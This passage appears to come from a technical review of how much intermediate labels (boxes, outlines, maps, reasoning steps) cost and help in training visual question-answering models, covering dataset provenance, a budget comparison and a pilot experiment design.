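Most of the drop in annotation time from 90 seconds to 23 comes from phrases that match nothing in the picture, which make up 88.5% of this dataset and which the models handle with almost no human help. A question-answering project mostly needs outlines of things that are in the picture, and for those the time saving is 36%. Annotators also spent time looking up unfamiliar foods, so phrases such as "dog" or "mug" would presumably take less time.

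In video, the proposals increased annotation time from 2,307 to 3,221 seconds per phrase, but annotators marked 9% more objects with them.

Carion and colleagues also trained SAM 3 on food labels that no person had checked. As the amount of data grew, its performance caught up with that from training on human-corrected food labels, provided that the training also included older, high-quality data on other subjects. Without the older data the gap was wider, mainly because the unchecked labels left out objects. An auxiliary loss on such labels would teach a finder to miss objects too.

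Models often both write and check the reasoning steps used as labels. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 mini received the picture, the question and the correct answer, and wrote the steps in between. In a second role, it revised faulty steps before a manual check, which included a program that looked for the correct answer in the last line. Because GPT-5 mini already had the answer, a correct last line is weak evidence that the earlier steps are right.

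*From Stages to States* (2026) is stricter. It does not allow the reasoning to refer to the supplied answer, and it uses a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to judge the quality of the reasoning. But the judge does not independently verify the answers, so a wrong answer in the source data could remain, supported by plausible reasoning. *VG-CoT* (2026) uses no manual annotation. It takes its bounding boxes from an object detector, supplemented by GQA's scene graphs.

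### The Visual CoT and Zebra-CoT datasets

*Visual CoT* (Shao, Zong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 438,000 questions, each with an answer and a box around the region that should help answer it. The boxes come from twelve older datasets. About 98,000 of the questions also have written reasoning steps, which GPT-4 generated from GQA's annotations. Several latent-token models trained on this dataset, which is called VisCoT in that work.

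| Source of the pictures | Questions | Source of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, receipts, infographics and other pictures with text | 115,000 | Text-recognition software finds words that match the answer |
| Flickr30k | 136,000 | Existing object boxes, with questions by GPT-4 |
| GQA, Open Images and VSR | 134,000 | Existing boxes around the objects in question |
| Visual7W | 43,000 | Existing boxes that came with the questions |
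| Birds | 10,000 | Existing annotations of birds |

About three quarters of the dataset reuses annotations that other projects had already paid for. The text-recognition labels carry the clearest risk of error. If the answer is "12.50" and that price appears twice on a receipt, matching the text cannot determine which one the question is about. Shao and colleagues describe a filter meant to keep only relevant boxes for such pictures, but they report no measured error rate in their account of how they generated the data.

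*Zebra-CoT* (2025) provides examples that alternate text with helper images such as crops, diagrams and candidate placements. Kang and colleagues used 162,000 examples for supervised training and another 20,000 for reinforcement learning. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) trained on a filtered version with 23,260 examples, of which 34% are visual search, 16% mazes, 16% chess, 12% chemistry and 8% graph algorithms. Tasks that involve planning or acting as a robot make up less than half a percent. The error rate probably differs a lot between subsets, because a program can draw the steps of a maze or a chess game exactly, while the quality of a visual search crop depends on how accurately its bounding box was placed.

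The size of a filtered set doesn't measure the error rate either, because a filter may discard examples for being too easy. Dirty data can lower accuracy by more than the labels raise it, as Li and colleagues found when they filtered Monet's training data. Anyone planning to train on one of these collections could first check a few hundred random examples by hand, which would take a day or less.

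### How many examples need labels

The most useful experiment would keep all the question-answer pairs, add labels to 1%, 5%, 25% and then 100% of them, and plot both accuracy and agreement. Gao and colleagues come close with their maps in metres, but they varied the total amount of training data, not just the share with labels.

| Training data used | Average, no map (%) | Average, map (%) | Direction, no map (%) | Direction, map (%) |
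|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.1 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 70.0 |
| 25% | 54.0 | 58.8 | 47.3 | 70.9 |
| 50% | 55.5 | 59.5 | 52.5 | 69.0 |
| 100% | 60.9 | 61.0 | 80.5 | 69.8 |

The model with maps did slightly better with 10% of the data than the model without maps did with 25%, and it did better with 25% than the other model did with 50%. So when data was limited, maps at least halved the number of examples needed to reach the same result. On direction questions, the model with maps stopped improving after the first 10% of the data, probably because of errors in its maps, and the model without maps eventually overtook it.

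Every example in the map columns had a map, so this is not evidence about partial supervision. The model also receives a map from separate vision tools at test time, so the advantage does not come from training labels alone.

The most encouraging result with few labels is from NS-VQA, which nearly solved CLEVR with a few hundred annotated programs and 4,000 labelled pictures. But CLEVR's questions come from templates, so a few hundred programs cover most of the patterns a parser has to handle, and the model did much worse on questions people wrote freely. In *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, rule-made labels for 5–10% of the questions were enough to train the modules, but the questions were chosen to suit those modules.

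HINT improved results on VQA-CP using human maps for about 6% of the data, but random maps produced as large a gain. When very few labels have a large effect, it is therefore worth running the random-label control before paying for more.

Semi-supervised concept bottlenecks train on many pictures with answers, but only some of the pictures also have concept labels. If the model is trained jointly, only the answer loss constrains the concept values of unlabelled pictures. That resembles training with a very small λ, the setting in which Parisini and colleagues found the most leakage. Answer accuracy could therefore hold up as the labelled share shrinks, even while the concepts stop meaning what their names suggest. A curve for such a model will not show this loss of meaning unless it includes the effect of correcting concepts by hand.

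The experiments described earlier on latent visual tokens and written maps compare labels on all the relevant training examples with labels on none. They don't measure how agreement or dependence changes with the number of labels, so it is unknown whether the first thousand labels produce most of the effect.

### Boxes or more questions: a budget

Suppose a project has 10,000 questions with answers, and each question involves two objects, such as a mug and a lamp. Drawing a box around one object takes 7.0 seconds, and a second person takes 9.0 seconds to check it. The boxes therefore take 32 seconds per question, or 89 hours for all 10,000. Papadopoulos and colleagues paid 15 cents per batch of ten pictures, or about $7.70 an hour. At that rate, the boxes would cost $684.

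The same money could buy more questions and answers about pictures that the project already has. Their number is

`N = 10,000 · s / t`

where s is the labelling time per question and t is the time to write and check one new question with its answer. The wage cancels out if both jobs pay the same.

The sources that give times for boxes and outlines don't give one for t, so the table's assumption of one minute per question is a guess. In *Toloka Visual Question Answering Benchmark* (2023), annotators drew a box around an object and then wrote a question that identifies it. The organisers found writing the questions the most challenging part of the task.

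| Label for both objects | Seconds per question | Hours | Cost | New questions for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 4.8 | 13 | $103 | 800 |
| Boxes, unchecked | 14 | 39 | $299 | 2,300 |
| Boxes, checked | 32 | 89 | $684 | 5,300 |
| Outlines, unchecked | 158 | 440 | $3,388 | 26,400 |

Actual labeling costs are higher. Papadopoulos and colleagues spent about two cents per box, a third more than the drawing time alone would cost at that wage, partly because each batch included a test picture. At $20 an hour, every cost in the table would be 2.6 times as high, but the last column would not change.

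Neither checked boxes nor 5,300 extra questions are the obvious choice for accuracy, because their estimated gains overlap so much. In the results of Gao and colleagues, the model without maps gained between 1.5 and 5.4 points for each doubling of its data. Going from 10,000 questions to 15,300 is about 0.6 of a doubling, so as a very rough estimate it might add 1 to 3 points. Box labels on GQA added about 1 point in the work of Liu and colleagues and 3 points with VisFIS. The figures for questions and boxes come from different models and tasks.

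More questions become the better use of the budget if a template or a language model can write usable ones, because t then shrinks to the time it takes to check them. Boxes become the better use if many questions share a picture, because annotators need to draw each box only once. Visual Genome has on average 17 questions and 30 labelled objects per picture, so 10,000 questions would need fewer than 600 pictures. Boxing every object in them would take about 18,000 boxes, slightly fewer than the 20,000 in the budget, and later questions about the same pictures would need no new boxes.

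Accuracy is the wrong measure of the labels' value if the main goal is a state that people can inspect. Box labels raised agreement in Subramanian and colleagues' networks even where accuracy stayed the same, whereas more answers do not specify which dogs `find` should include.

Bearman and colleagues compared types of label at the same annotation budget on a related task, in which a model must label every pixel of a photograph by the kind of object it belongs to. Models trained on points beat those trained on whole-image labels, squiggles or full outlines by 2.7 to 20.8 percentage points of overlap with the correct regions. Their annotation timings help explain the advantage over outlines. Annotators could mark points on all 10,582 training pictures in 65 hours, but could fully outline only about 980 pictures in the same time.

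For question answering, one would start from the same 10,000 questions and train four models:

1. with 5,300 additional questions and no boxes;
2. with boxes on all the original questions;
3. with boxes on half of them and 2,650 additional questions;
4. with the boxes shuffled between questions, as a control.

The number of additional questions should come from a timed trial, not from the one-minute guess. The comparison needs several training runs of each model and a large test set. If both models are around 60% accurate and each is tested on its own n questions, the difference between them has a standard error of about √(0.48/n), so a one-point difference reaches two standard errors only with about 19,000 questions per model. Testing both models on the same questions lowers that number, because they will get many of the same ones right. The experimenter should also measure agreement and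 dependence. Otherwise the comparison will favour whichever purchase raises accuracy, even if nobody can trust the boxes.

### Labels for checking

A project that trains only on answers still needs labels to inspect its model's states, because measuring agreement means comparing those states with correct values. The held-out set can be small. For a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a map is fully correct, the 95% margin of error with n examples is at most about 1/√n, so 400 examples give a margin of at most about 5 percentage points. Checked boxes for 400 questions would cost about $27 at the wage above.

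The labels used to check a model should not come from the same source as the labels used to train it. If a detector that overlooks small dogs supplied both, a model that had learned to overlook them would score well. Having two people label some of the examples also helps, because their agreement gives a sense of what score to expect. For boxes in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, expert annotations overlapped by 88%.

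Checking hidden vectors takes more labels, because a probe needs one labelled set for training and another for testing. If a probe trained on 300 labelled pictures cannot recover an object's position from the vectors, 300 may have been too few. Training it on 100, 200 and then 300 pictures would help to show whether that is the problem, because a score that is still rising at 300 suggests a shortage of labels. A depth estimator can label any number of pictures for depth without human labelling, but the probe's score then measures agreement with the estimator, including its mistakes.

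### A pilot before buying

Before paying for 10,000 labels, a team can run a pilot to find out whether the model would benefit from having the correct value. The pilot needs about 400 questions with hand-made labels, which can later be part of the checking set if nobody trains on them.

1. Give the model each question with its picture and the true intermediate value, for instance the coordinates of both boxes.
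2. Give it the same questions with a dummy value in the same format, taken from another question.
3. Compare the two accuracies.

The dummy matters because extra tokens or a familiar format can change accuracy regardless of their content. If the two versions disagree on 15% of 400 questions, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 5 points or more.

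Gao and colleagues ran a similar test, but without a dummy, when they replaced the estimated map with the true one. Both maps have the same format, so the 15-point gain must come from the difference in contents, which is a strong reason to spend money on better maps.

A small gap is harder to interpret. The value may add nothing to what the model already gets from the image, as with the crops for which training with dummy tokens worked as well as training with real ones. Or the model may be unable to use the value, as when the 3-billion-parameter model in MindCube did worse with a true map than without one. To tell which explanation is right, the experimenter can let the model reason before it answers, or fine-tune it briefly with the value in its input, once with true values and once with dummies. Fine-tuning takes perhaps a thousand further labels, which would cost about $68 for checked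 boxes.

A large gap does not guarantee that training will help, because the model must later produce the value itself. The model trained on shape-rotation puzzles, for example, could use the true tokens but never learned to generate useful ones. The thousand labels can also be used to test whether a model can learn to produce the value. If a model is trained on them to predict the value and its agreement improves steadily as labels are added, buying more is reasonable. If agreement stays near chance, the task may be too hard for the model to learn from any affordable number of labels.

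The pilot can also pass simply because the drawing given to the model contains the answer, as a drawing of the correct route through a maze does. Only the prediction test checks whether the model could work out the drawing more easily than the answer.

Comparing true with dummy values can also miss a benefit. Liu and colleagues' box decoder raised accuracy slightly even though they removed it after training, and supplying the boxes as input would not have revealed this. But when the answer is supposed to depend on the state, the accuracy gap between true and dummy values is roughly the most that labels can add, because the model's own estimates will rarely be better than the true values. If that gap is smaller than the 1 to 3 points that extra questions might add, a project aimed only at accuracy would do better to buy the questions.
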